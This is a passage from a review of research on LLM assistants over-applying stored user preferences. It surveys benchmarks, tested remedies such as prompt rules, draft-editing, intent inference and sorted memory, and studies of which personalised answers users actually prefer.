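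Preferences and instructions are hard to separate in practice. One PERG preference is for a summary of key points before the answer, which prescribes an order and is nearly as easy to check as an IFBench command. The same wording can also serve as either, since "use short paragraphs" is a command when it is part of a request but works more like a preference when it is stored in memory. The difference is whether the user has specified when it applies. Even "always use emojis" leaves some doubt, because someone who types that into a settings box probably isn't thinking about letters to the tax office.

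### Better instruction following, more misplaced preferences

The BenchPreS results suggest that models that follow instructions better over-personalise more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if over-personalisation were an ordinary instruction-following failure.

Yoon and colleagues had ruled out forgetting, since even Mistral 7B, which left out half of the suitable preferences, could list them all when asked. They also tested the effect of reasoning, the text a model generates before answering, by comparing the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B, and K-EXAONE-236B with reasoning switched on and off. In both pairs, reasoning raised the IFBench score and the share of suitable preferences that the model applied, but also the misapplication rate.

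Two examples suggest that reasoning can help a model reject a preference, but only if the model asks whether the preference suits the task. In one failure, the model listed a school newsletter format, a sarcastic tone, a teacher's perspective, bold type and the nickname "Joker" as "key requirements" and ticked off each one, treating every preference as a command. In a successful case, a model preparing a letter for an immigration interview went through a similar list, noted that sarcasm was inappropriate in a legal document, and left it out.

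This evidence comes from only two model families. The Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3 are also separate releases, so their training may differ in other ways. A model that gave more weight to its memory would also apply more preferences of both kinds, even if its skill at following instructions played no part.

### Preferences can also weaken instruction following

The two kinds of failure are not independent, however. Okite and colleagues found that adding a preference made most models less likely to give their answer in the expected format. They counted a delivery failure whenever their software couldn't find a chosen option in the response, and calculated

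relative rise = (failure rate with a preference − failure rate without) / failure rate without

Failures rose by over 40% in 8 of 12 models. Only Qwen3-8B with reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which also reasons before it answers, showed no increase. Okite and colleagues give only relative figures, so the practical size of the effect is unclear. A 40% rise could mean going from 10 failures in 1,000 responses to 14, or from 200 to 280.

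Okite and colleagues conclude that models lose some of their ability to follow instructions because they fixate on the preference. But the prompt lists the options by letter and includes only the request "Which of the options best answers the question?", with no instruction to reply with a letter. A model that explains the right answer in prose has arguably followed the prompt, and many of PERG's preferences, such as those for background or practical examples, encourage prose. Okite and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to match each such response to an option, so a missing letter alone should not have raised the breakage rate.

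Stronger evidence would come from requests with explicit commands that a preference might override, such as the Direct Conflict cases in PCA-Bench. In those cases, newer models rarely broke a stated requirement in order to follow a preference.

### Whether the models are just obeying the prompt

Many benchmark prompts tell the model to personalise, so a model that applies a preference where it isn't relevant may be following instructions. This objection applies most strongly to PERG. Its system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question, states the preference and then adds, "Tailor your answer to their preference." The model that chose "large city" over "university" because the user disliked uncreative responses was doing something close to what this prompt asked. PERG has no run without that sentence, so it's unclear how much of the breakage the sentence caused.

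The objection is weaker against BenchPreS because its prompt uses OpenAI's wording, in which memories only "should be considered". If models misapply preferences because they obey that wording, people using a product with the same wording would get the same unsuitable letters.

Lu and colleagues tested the objection more directly on models from 2026. In contrast to PERG's prompt, their standard prompt for PairPref tells the model to use memories when relevant and not to force them into the answer. Removing this advice changed the rate at which models selected a misplaced preference by less than 3 percentage points in all eight models, and Claude Opus 5's rate stayed at 11.5%.

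Lu and colleagues also moved the memories from the system prompt to the user's message or to earlier turns of the conversation. Misplaced use rose slightly in all eight models, by at most 7 points. It would probably have fallen if models had been treating the preferences as orders because they were in the system prompt, which developers normally write and models learn to give extra authority. These results cover only the selection test, in which models chose between ready-made replies.

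In the experiments on Apply bias, a plainer instruction reduced one small model's shift towards applying preferences. So obedience to the prompt probably explains part of the problem, and more of it in some models than in others.

### What an explicit rule shows

Yoon and colleagues added two sentences to their prompt, telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86% to 13%, and the model still applied most of the suitable preferences. Gemini evidently could recognise that a loan officer wouldn't expect jokes, but it mostly didn't act on this under the original prompt.

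This fits the obedience explanation, and a result for Qwen3-235B fits it even better. Without the rule, the reasoning version misapplied more preferences than the non-reasoning version, but with the rule it misapplied fewer and applied more of the suitable ones. Reasoning seems to have helped the model do whatever the prompt emphasised, and the original prompt emphasised only the memories.

Although the rule helps, the original error was not an instruction-following failure, because the first prompt contained no instruction to suppress anything. Once the rule makes the unstated expectation explicit, the remaining errors are harder to classify. A model that still greets the loan officer as "Financial Wizard" may have ignored the rule, or it may have followed the rule but misjudged what the norms allow.

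A rule can also reduce errors just by making a model more reluctant to use preferences at all. Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies. Claude Opus 5 then selected fewer misplaced preferences but also fewer suitable ones, so its selectivity barely moved, from 64.9 points to 64.0. Selectivity also changed by less than 2 points in GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The other four models gained roughly 4 to 13 points, so the rule helped some models tell when a preference applies.

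Another problem with longer prompts is that an improvement may come from something other than the rule. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes a prompt that combined rules about memory with general advice on conversation. The researchers compared this prompt with a version containing only the general advice in 80 scenarios. The results were consistent with a modest benefit from the memory rules but didn't establish one. This is less of a concern for BenchPreS, which added only two sentences, both about preferences.

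### Distraction and the cost of a format

Two older findings resemble over-personalisation because they also involve extra text that makes answers worse, but the model's task is different in each case.

| Effect | Text in the input | What the model should do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | A command that applies | Carry it out | It leaves the command undone |
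| Over-personalisation | A preference with no stated scope | Decide whether it applies | It applies the preference where it doesn't belong |
| Distraction | An irrelevant fact | Ignore it | It uses the fact in its answer |
| Cost of a format | A format demand that applies | Meet it and still answer correctly | It meets the demand, but the answer gets worse |

In the best-known study of distraction, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems sharply lowered accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in later models, with one extra clause lowering accuracy by up to 65%. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, and models subtracted the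 five.

The kiwi error resembles recommending music with a strong rhythm to someone trying to sleep, because in both cases the misleading text is on the same topic as the question. But a remark about small kiwis isn't a request. If distraction explained over-personalisation, a neutral fact about the user should do about as much harm as a preference.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) includes such a test, which measured the news outlets six models cited and used a memory about the user's houseplant as a control. Compared with no memory, the houseplant memory produced no detectable change in any of five measures, including how often the models cited left-wing or right-wing outlets. Memories of which outlets the user preferred did change the citations, even compared with the houseplant memory, so the content of a memory mattered, at least for citations. PersistBench also suggests that content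 matters, because randomly pairing memories with the wrong requests removed most of the leakage.

Format demands can lower accuracy even when the model meets them. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that models reasoned less well when asked to answer in structured, machine-readable formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally lowered performance more. The software company .txt disputed this in *Say What You Mean* (2024). It reran some of the tasks with revised prompts and found that structured answers were at least as accurate as unstructured ones. The company makes tools for structured output, so it has an interest in the result, but its test suggests that some of the reported loss came from the prompts.

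Some of the breakage in PERG seems to come from the response format the user prefers. For example, Mistral-7B got an algebra problem wrong when the user wanted concise solutions. A direct command to be concise might have caused the same mistake, in which case the error would have little to do with how models treat preferences.

### The same sentence in three roles

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a model nearly the same words as an instruction, a preference and a neutral fact. For example:

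- **Instruction, in the request:** "Give a short, simple answer."
- **Preference, in memory:** "The user prefers short, simple answers."
- **Neutral fact, in memory:** "The user's bank prefers short, simple answers on its forms."

Each version would go with some requests that suit a short answer, such as the definition of inflation, and some that don't, such as a full explanation of pension options. A run with none of the three would provide the baseline. The explanations predict different results:

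| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Distraction | The neutral fact does about as much harm as the preference |
| Cost of a format | The instruction and the preference do similar harm, and most of it disappears when answers of the same length are compared |
| Obedience | The model follows the preference about as often as the instruction, even where a short answer doesn't suit the request |
| Selectivity | The model follows the preference only where a short answer suits the request |

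*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes close to this experiment. Its test has 100 everyday decisions in which a short answer could leave out something important. In one, the user has a petrol generator and an attached garage, and asks where to put the generator out of the rain. A good answer must warn her about carbon monoxide. An answer counts as incomplete if two LLM judges agree that it lacks at least one critical point.

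The question and the relevant facts stay the same, while the other information about the user changes. In one version, memory includes three irrelevant lines. In another, it describes her as anxious about detailed information and "not good with numbers", without saying what kind of answer she wants. A third stores "Prefers short, simple answers", and a fourth puts "Please keep it simple" in the question itself. These are the shares of incomplete answers:

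| Model | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant lines | Anxious user | Stored preference | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 28% | 38% | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 6% | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 14% | 19% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 14% | 13% |

Averaged over the five models, the stored preference (28%) was nearly as harmful as the direct request (30%), and both were far more harmful than the irrelevant lines (12%). This suggests that the models fail mainly because they obey the preference, rather than because the extra text distracts them, but the models differ a lot. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro reacted more strongly to the request, and Gemini to the stored preference. Gemini was also easily disturbed by any added text, as the irrelevant lines raised its rate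 by 12 points, a quarter of the 48 points that the preference added.

The comparison isn't exact, because the stored preference mentions short answers and the request doesn't. The preference is also in the system prompt, while the request is in the question. The irrelevant lines don't reuse the preference's words, whereas the neutral fact in the ideal experiment would. Every question has critical points that a short answer might lose, so the test can't show whether models would follow the preference more readily where it was harmless. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer, Cahyono, is not an expert in their subjects.

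The results for the anxious user are harder to explain as obedience, because her memory contains no request. All five models still left out more than they did with only the relevant facts, although only three clearly did worse than with the irrelevant lines. DeepSeek's reasoning shows that it was not merely distracted, but turned a description of the user into a preference and applied it. In 78% of its reasoning texts for this user, it decided to leave out information because of who she was, compared with 1% when memory held only the relevant facts. It usually planned to omit "numbers" or "details", not a particular warning.

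Much of the damage in this test came from shortening the answers, as expected when a format limits what an answer can include. The stored preference cut Gemini's median answer from 482 words to 38. Cahyono pooled all five models and compared answers written with a preference, an anxious user or both in memory with answers written with neither. Answers written with these memories were incomplete more often, by 14 percentage points overall but by only 3 among answers of the same length. A short answer could still be safe. With the preference stored, Gemini once used 23 words to tell the generator's owner to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, the garage and any windows or doors.

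## Remedies that have been tested

To keep a user's taste for jokes out of a letter to the tax office, a developer can change the prompt, have the model edit a draft, have it work out what the user wants before answering, reorganise the memory, or alter the model itself. Any of these can also remove relevant preferences. The user may be worse off if the assistant leaves out the jokes but also stops taking her veganism into account.

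### Telling the model to be selective

The cheapest remedy is an extra instruction. All four models in the comparison improved when Yoon and colleagues added their two-sentence rule about suppressing unsuitable preferences:

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% → 12.80% | 88.69% → 84.87% | 2.2 → 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% → 14.04% | 87.93% → 84.75% | 34.9 → 70.7 |
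| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% → 21.52% | 87.33% → 86.55% | 46.4 → 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% → 40.68% | 87.63% → 84.84% | 26.5 → 44.2 |

With the instruction, Gemini's messages each contained about 2.4 fewer unsuitable preferences, but Gemini also left out one additional suitable preference in about every 15 messages. GPT-5.2 was the most selective of the four models under the original prompt, but Gemini and Claude were more selective than GPT-5.2 with the instruction.

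The instruction may do more harm outside BenchPreS. About two-thirds of the benchmark's preferences are unsuitable, so a model that becomes more reluctant to use preferences will usually be right. In an ordinary chat, more preferences may be suitable. The instruction also resembles the guideline that told annotators to reject preferences that conflict with communicative norms, so it gave the models something like the criteria they were scored on. That is legitimate for a product that writes formal letters, but it may help less with a request for dinner ideas, where no obvious norm applies. On PairPref's everyday situations, a stricter prompt helped only four of the eight models.

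A milder instruction failed in RPEval. Feng and colleagues' basic prompt tells the model that it needs to refer to the user's preferences. Their reminder tells it to refer to them "appropriately" and adds that some may be inappropriate and can be ignored. They tested both prompts on lists of preferences from RPEval and on failures collected from a commercial assistant. In the table, a case counts as correct only if the answer handles every preference correctly.

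| Prompt | RPEval: cases correct | Commercial: cases correct | Commercial: severity of errors (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.3% | 48.2% | 1.90 |
| Reminder | 1.3% | 12.6% | 3.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.7% | 34.2% | 2.22 |

The reminder might do nothing because it still tells the model to refer to the preferences, only permits it to ignore some of them, and gives no test for deciding which. The BenchPreS instruction, by contrast, requires the model to suppress preferences and names a standard. But the reminder's wording doesn't explain why accuracy on the commercial cases fell by 36 points.

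In RPEval, the reminder didn't make models noticeably more likely to ignore a preference. When a single preference should have been ignored, GPT-4.1's written answers were correct 6% of the time with the basic prompt and 2% with the reminder. It is therefore unlikely that the models took the permission too far and ignored preferences that mattered. The reminder may instead have drawn more attention to the preferences.

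The way the cases were chosen could also matter, because they are failures of a working product that had its own prompt. If that prompt resembled the reminder, the cases would be ones where such a prompt had already failed, so the reminder would be almost certain to score badly. Running the product's own prompt on the same cases would test this.

Step-by-step reasoning also made written answers worse in RPEval. The share of irrelevant preferences that Qwen2.5-7B correctly ignored fell from 46% to 2%, and the three larger models ignored none. The prompt is probably responsible, because it contains instructions to combine the user's preferences with the situation and finish with a "personalized suggestion or answer". In the labelling task, the model only has to reason about what role a preference should play, and reasoning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on irrelevant preferences from 26% to 46%.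 Reasoning also helped in BenchPreS when the model checked whether a preference applied instead of assuming it did.

### Answering first and editing afterwards

Pref-Aligner, the method Okite and colleagues propose for PERG, keeps the preferences away from the model until it has answered. It uses the same model twice:

1. The model receives only the question and writes a draft.
2. In a second call, it receives the question, the draft and the preferences. It edits the draft if a preference is relevant and otherwise returns it unchanged.

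With Pref-Aligner, if the user wants concise solutions, the first model call can work through the algebra in full and the second can remove the working. This should prevent the error in which Mistral-7B skipped the calculation and gave the wrong integer. The idea comes from an earlier method, Aligner, which uses a separately trained model to correct answers, but Pref-Aligner needs no training.

These are the results with one relevant preference, on three of PERG's error rates:

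| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6% → 1.1% | 4.4% → 5.6% | 9.0% → 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8% → 3.7% | 3.2% → 3.6% | 12.6% → 6.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3% → 14.9% | 12.9% → 5.3% | 26.1% → 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% → 12.5% | 7.6% → 7.0% | 20.9% → 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% → 30.9% | 12.4% → 4.2% | 33.8% → 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% → 2.4% | 7.2% → 26.1% | 20.5% → 27.4% |
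| Janus-7B | 21.9% → 5.2% | 19.5% → 87.4% | 34.6% → 88.9% |

Okite and colleagues report an average improvement of 25%, but that average can't include Qwen3-8B or Janus-7B, which both got worse. Their main comparison shows only the first four models in the table, and the others appear in the appendix.

A low breakage rate can be misleading, because a second call that leaves the draft unchanged avoids breaking the answer but also fails to personalise it. Janus's breakage rate fell to 5.2%, but it followed the preference in only about one answer in eight, so it presumably returned most drafts nearly unchanged. Qwen3-8B did the same to a lesser extent.

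Mistral-7B had the opposite problem, because its editing step lost correct answers whether or not the preferences were relevant. When all the preferences are irrelevant, the second call should return the draft unchanged and breakage should be zero, but Mistral's was 30.9%, the same as with a relevant preference. The overall increase in breakage came entirely from the MMLU exam questions, where it rose from 27.3% to 40.8%. It fell by more than 10 points on the other two sets. MMLU answers often contain long working, and the second call has to reproduce the whole response in a structured data format. A weak model might drop the chosen option or try to solve the problem again.

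The method did best with the mixed list of one relevant and five irrelevant preferences. Llama-3.3-70B's robustness error fell from 20.9% to 6.8%, mainly because it followed the relevant preference much more often. But the wording of the prompts may account for some of the improvement. The second call includes an instruction to act only on relevant preferences, while the ordinary prompt includes an instruction to tailor the answer to the user's preference. A fairer comparison would also limit the ordinary prompt's instruction to relevant preferences.

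The extra call alone doesn't explain the gains. Okite and colleagues also tested self-criticism, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, and this takes an extra call too. On the MMLU questions with one relevant preference, Pref-Aligner had a lower robustness error than self-criticism for three of the four models tested with both methods. Mistral-7B was again the exception, with an error of 43.1% under Pref-Aligner and 27.3% under self-criticism.

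Pref-Aligner also worked when Llama-3.1-8B wrote out solutions to competition mathematics problems. Breakage fell from 23.8% to 9.4%, and alignment failure fell from 46.6% to 7.6%.

The method works well for preferences about presentation, which are the only relevant ones in PERG. It works less well for the vegan user's dinner plan. If the first call plans a week of meals around meat and fish, the second has to replace nearly everything and might miss an ingredient such as fish sauce. The method also doesn't solve the problem of the tax letter, because the second call would still have to decide whether a preference for jokes is relevant, and the preference is relevant in the sense that it concerns tone.

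### Inferring what the user meant

RP-Reasoner, which Feng and colleagues developed with RPEval, makes the model decide how to use each preference before it answers. It treats the request as evidence of what the user wants. If i is a possible intent, q the request and m the memory, then

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

This is Bayes' rule. The left side is the probability that the user has a certain intent, given her request and the stored memory about her. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that she would word the request this way if she had that intent. The second, the prior, is the probability of that intent before she wrote the request. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each product must be divided by the sum of the products for all possible intents to give a probability.

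One example is the user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her fall asleep. The possible intents are RPEval's three labels, and the numbers are invented.

| Intent | Likelihood | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 65% |
| Support | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 30% |
| Dominate | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 5% |

The prior slightly favours Support, because someone who likes strong rhythms often wants them in her audio. The likelihood reverses this, because a request that doesn't mention rhythm is evidence against Support and stronger evidence against Dominate.

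This reasoning is weaker when the user knows what the assistant remembers. A vegan may leave her diet out of a request for dinner ideas because she has already told the assistant about it. The assistant can then infer little from her silence and has to rely on its prior about what she wants. That prior is reliable for a diet, since a vegan almost always wants vegan food. It is less reliable for a preference such as short answers, which the user may want only on some days.

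RP-Reasoner uses ranks instead of calculating these probabilities. One call to the model ranks the three intents by how well the request would express each of them, and another ranks them by how plausible each is for this user. The program adds the two ranks and chooses the intent with the lowest total, breaking ties at random. In the example, Ignore is first by likelihood and second by prior, and Support is second by likelihood and first by prior, so both total 3. Because ranks discard the size of each difference, the program would choose between them at random, even though the formula favours Ignore by more than two to one.

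The implementation also departs from the formula by including the request in the prompt for the second ranking, even though the prior is supposed to be independent of the request. The two rankings are therefore better understood as two opinions about the same question than as a likelihood and a prior. They still seem to have opposite effects, since when Feng and colleagues tested them separately, the first made models more cautious about using preferences and the second made them more willing.

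### What RP-Reasoner gained

RP-Reasoner greatly improved written answers when the memory held a single preference. The table gives the share of answers that treated the preference correctly, compared with the basic prompt:

| Model | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 78% | 94% → 78% | 60% → 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% → 72% | 100% → 94% | 96% → 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% → 70% | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
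| GPT-5 | 7% → 72% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The larger models lost almost nothing in proper personalisation. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 16 points on preferences that could have improved the answer.

More computation alone didn't produce a similar gain. When GPT-5 had to label each preference in a list, it was right 40% of the time with the basic prompt and 52% when it reasoned three times and took a majority vote. With RP-Reasoner, which needed fewer calls than the vote, it was right 70% of the time. But RP-Reasoner's prompts define the labels more fully than the basic prompt. According to one prompt, leaving out a Dominate preference makes the response incorrect, which is close to the standard used to label the data. Some of the gain may come from these definitions, which a developer could add to an ordinary prompt.

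The results for longer lists are much less encouraging. When every preference in the list was irrelevant, the three larger models went from never handling the whole list correctly to doing so in 42% to 63% of answers. When the list mixed relevant and irrelevant preferences, no model got more than 4% of the lists entirely right. The share of individual preferences handled correctly hardly changed for the larger models, and it fell from 57% to 51% for Qwen2.5-7B. The mixed-list results matter most for a product because real memories contain both relevant and irrelevant preferences.

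The models got better at labelling mixed lists. GPT-5's accuracy on individual preferences rose from 43% to 69%, but its answers didn't improve to match. This may be because the model receives the decisions in the final call as a string such as "AABBC", with one letter per preference, and has to match each letter to the right preference while writing. Spelling out each decision in words might work better.

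RP-Reasoner correctly handled 73.4% of the cases that the commercial assistant had failed, compared with 48.2% for the basic prompt, and cut the severity of errors from 1.90 to 1.07. The net gain equals about half of the cases that the basic prompt got wrong. Feng and colleagues say that the method resolved about 80% of the commercial assistant's failures, but this overstates its effect because the basic prompt already handled some of them.

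### Reorganising the memory

The remedies so far don't change the content of the memory. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the stored statements under headings, without changing the statements or the model. A plain list might put the user's diabetes next to her husband's name and her trip in May. Sorting puts each under a heading such as "Health", "Personal" or "Schedule", which should make it easier for the model to leave out the rest when answering a question about the trip.

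A language model does the sorting. Hannoon and colleagues tried three versions:

- **Fixed:** eleven set headings, including health, education, employment, finance and legal matters.
- **Dynamic:** the same headings, but the sorting model can add others, such as "Family".
- **Tree:** the fixed headings, each divided into subheadings.

One study tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on PersistBench. It also tested the usual alternative, showing the model only memories whose embeddings are similar enough to the request.

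| Memory format | Average change in leakage (points) | Needed memory missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | – | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | −5.7 | 24.4% |
| Dynamic headings | −8.8 | 20.7% |
| Similar memories only | −31.8 | 71.3% |

Filtering by similarity cut leakage from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the models then failed in most cases to properly use the memories they needed, as expected from the argument against similarity of topic. Dynamic headings reduced leakage in every model, most of all in DeepSeek V3.2 (from 69.0% to 55.0%), and slightly improved the use of needed memories. The tree reduced leakage by only 4.2 points, so finer sorting isn't necessarily better.

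Dynamic headings reduced failures modestly, but models still failed nearly half of the leakage cases on average. Adding an instruction about how to use memories reduced failures slightly further, so developers can combine the two methods.

Headings also address only one kind of misplaced preference, the kind that crosses from one area of life to another, as in PersistBench's leakage cases. In the bedtime example, a taste for strong rhythms and a request for sleep audio would fit under the same heading, so the headings would not keep them apart. A preference for jokes has no obvious place among the eleven headings, because it can affect an answer on any subject. Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting worked best when a memory and a request each belonged clearly to one area, and that leakage persisted when a memory spanned several.

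Sorting barely changed the rate of sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. This makes sense because a mistaken belief about vitamin B12 and the question about supplements both belong under "Health".

### Changing the model

Training could teach a model to weigh preferences properly without further instructions. Yoon and colleagues suggest training on reasoning in which the model lists the stored preferences, checks each against the reader and the task, and excludes those that don't fit. They found this pattern in successful answers but didn't test it as a training method.

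Cao and colleagues developed a training method alongside MemCalib. The benchmark's labels for each statement give a more precise signal than a single verdict on the answer, because they distinguish overusing one statement from neglecting another. MemCalib's scoring rule also penalises ignoring the memory. In the dinner-plan example, an assistant that ignored the whole profile would score 0.125, while the plan with too much chilli and a needless bicycle ride scored 0.25. Training with this rule would therefore favour clumsy personalisation over none, and accurate personalisation over both.

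Whether such training carries over to other kinds of preference depends on the training data. Many of the statements in MemCalib aren't preferences, so a model could learn to weigh a medical condition correctly and still apply a user's preference for emojis to a loan application.

Sun and colleagues designed Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS) for cases in which a user's history distorts a factual answer. When FPPS detects such a case, it adjusts the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to remove the history's influence. It does not change the model's weights. The detection step is essential because a method that always removed that influence would fail the personal questions in PFQABench.

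FPPS raised factual accuracy on PFQABench to at least 75% in nearly every combination, the largest gain of any remedy on factual questions. But the prompts had told models to answer from the user's history, so FPPS may have been partly undoing that instruction. A developer could do the same by telling the model to use the history only when it helps. FPPS also doesn't directly apply to jokes or emojis, since they don't make an answer false.

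### What the remedies cost and who tested them

| Remedy | Extra work for each request | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity instruction | None | Control of the prompt |
| Pref-Aligner | A second call that rewrites the answer | A model that edits reliably |
| RP-Reasoner | Two ranking calls before the answer | A model that follows the chosen strategy |
| Structured memory | Little, if the sorted memory is saved | A model to sort the memory |
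| Training on MemCalib | None after training | Access to the weights and a label for each statement |
| FPPS | An adjustment while the model runs | Access to the activations |

Feng and colleagues report that RP-Reasoner costs about twice as much as step-by-step prompting. Pref-Aligner also delays the reply, because the user sees nothing until the second call begins, and the unseen draft may be much longer than the final answer. Sorting a memory doesn't depend on the request, so an assistant could do it once and repeat it only when the memory changes. A company that rents its model from another developer can use any of the first four remedies but usually not the last two.

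Most of the gains come from researchers testing a remedy on their own benchmark. This applies to the selectivity instruction, Pref-Aligner, FPPS and most of the evidence for RP-Reasoner. People who know how a test defines an error are likely to design a remedy that prevents that error, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The commercial cases give RP-Reasoner some support from outside RPEval, although the same team reports them and the product's developers helped select failures for the research.

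Structured memory had a somewhat more independent test because a largely different group built PersistBench, though the two papers share an author, Ivaxi Sheth. Jang and colleagues' correction for Apply bias is the clearest case of a remedy tested on other people's benchmarks, and it only slightly lowered leakage on RPEval's stated preferences. Gains on other groups' benchmarks have thus been smaller than the largest gains on researchers' own benchmarks, but with only two such remedies, the difference could reflect weaker methods.

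## Evidence from users, raters and products

A fix that raises a benchmark score helps users only if the benchmark counts the right things as errors. Most of the labels come from researchers or language models, and most of the users are invented. Jain and colleagues used the real histories of 38 students, but a model still judged the advice. People might not mind some answers that benchmarks count as errors, and LLM judges might miss misplaced preferences.

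### Answers based on people's own memories

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Each participant ran a prompt in ChatGPT that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added things they had done in the past month. For each question, software fetched the nine stored items closest to it in meaning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered once with those items and once without, and the participant chose the answer they would rather receive.

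The researchers used three prompts for the answers with memory. Under the conservative prompt, the model was to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Under the ordinary prompt, it could use any relevant memory and could also personalise the examples in a factual answer. Under the aggressive prompt, it had to look for connections to the user's life in every case.

| Prompt | Comparisons | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
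|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 217 | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 468 | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 136 | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The paper gives only percentages for each prompt, so the number of comparisons per prompt is inferred from those percentages and the published totals of 821 comparisons and 148 ties (18%).

Participants chose the answer with memory less often as the prompts became more aggressive, as we would expect if over-personalisation bothers people, but the evidence for this trend is weak. Under the aggressive prompt, participants chose the answer without memory 67 times and the answer with memory 47 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7.5% of the time. The splits under the other two prompts could easily be due to chance. Each participant also made about nine comparisons, and one person's choices tend to resemble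 each other, which makes the results even less certain.

The comparisons don't represent everyday use either. For each participant, a language model picked 15 pairs from about 100 candidates, favouring those in which memory had changed the answer most. This would have removed most cases where the answering model sensibly left the memories out, so 38.7% is not the share of ordinary answers that memory improves. Participants also knew that the two answers differed in their use of memory, so they may have noticed personal remarks they would otherwise have overlooked.

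### Which models' personalisation people liked

The results with the ordinary prompt varied a lot between models:

| Model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

These figures must leave out some of the comparisons made with that prompt. The overall share of ties (19.4%) is possible only if Gemini wrote at most 15% of the pairs, but the overall preference for memory (38.7%) is possible only if it wrote at least 40%. Still, the same pattern appears among the 291 comparisons in which participants had a clear preference. The published rates imply that they chose the answer with memory in 34 of 45 pairs written by Claude, 57 of 110 written by GPT-5.2, and 40 of 136 written by Gemini.

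This roughly agrees with the benchmarks. In BenchPreS, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones, while GPT-5.2 was the most selective model. In PersistBench, Gemini 3 Pro leaked far more than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison covers models from three companies, and only GPT-5.2 was the same version throughout, but the agreement suggests that the benchmarks measure something users care about.

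Individual choices can be harder to reconcile with a benchmark's rules. One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. Memory included that this person was most productive around noon, and the answer with memory suggested working from noon to 2 p.m. The answer without memory suggested working whenever the participant focused best. The participant rated the answer without memory "much better" and gave no reason.

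The fact about noon would be relevant under most of the benchmarks' rules. But if the participant asked at 3 p.m., noon had already passed. The answer without memory also had a fuller plan, with an evening rehearsal and time for final checks in the morning, so the choice may have had little to do with memory.

### Predicting what people will choose

The same researchers tested whether automatic judges could predict the 291 clear preferences. They gave GPT-5.2 the question, the memories and both answers, and asked it which answer the user would prefer. They also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model trained to score answers as people would.

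| Predictor | Correct predictions | Chose the answer with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memory | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with explicit criteria | 59.6% | Not reported |
| Skywork, given the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% |
| Skywork, not given the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% |
| The researchers' own reward model | 72.8% | Not reported |

Participants chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, so GPT-5.2 and Skywork favoured personalised answers much more than people did when they could see the memories. A developer who used such a judge to choose between two versions of an assistant might pick the one that brings up the user's life more often, even if users like it less.

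The researchers' model compares the two answers on 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether an answer assumes too much about the user. A language model proposed the features after seeing examples of people's choices. The model then calculates

P(the user prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

where each x is the difference on one feature, each w is its learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers tested the model only on participants whose choices it had not seen during training.

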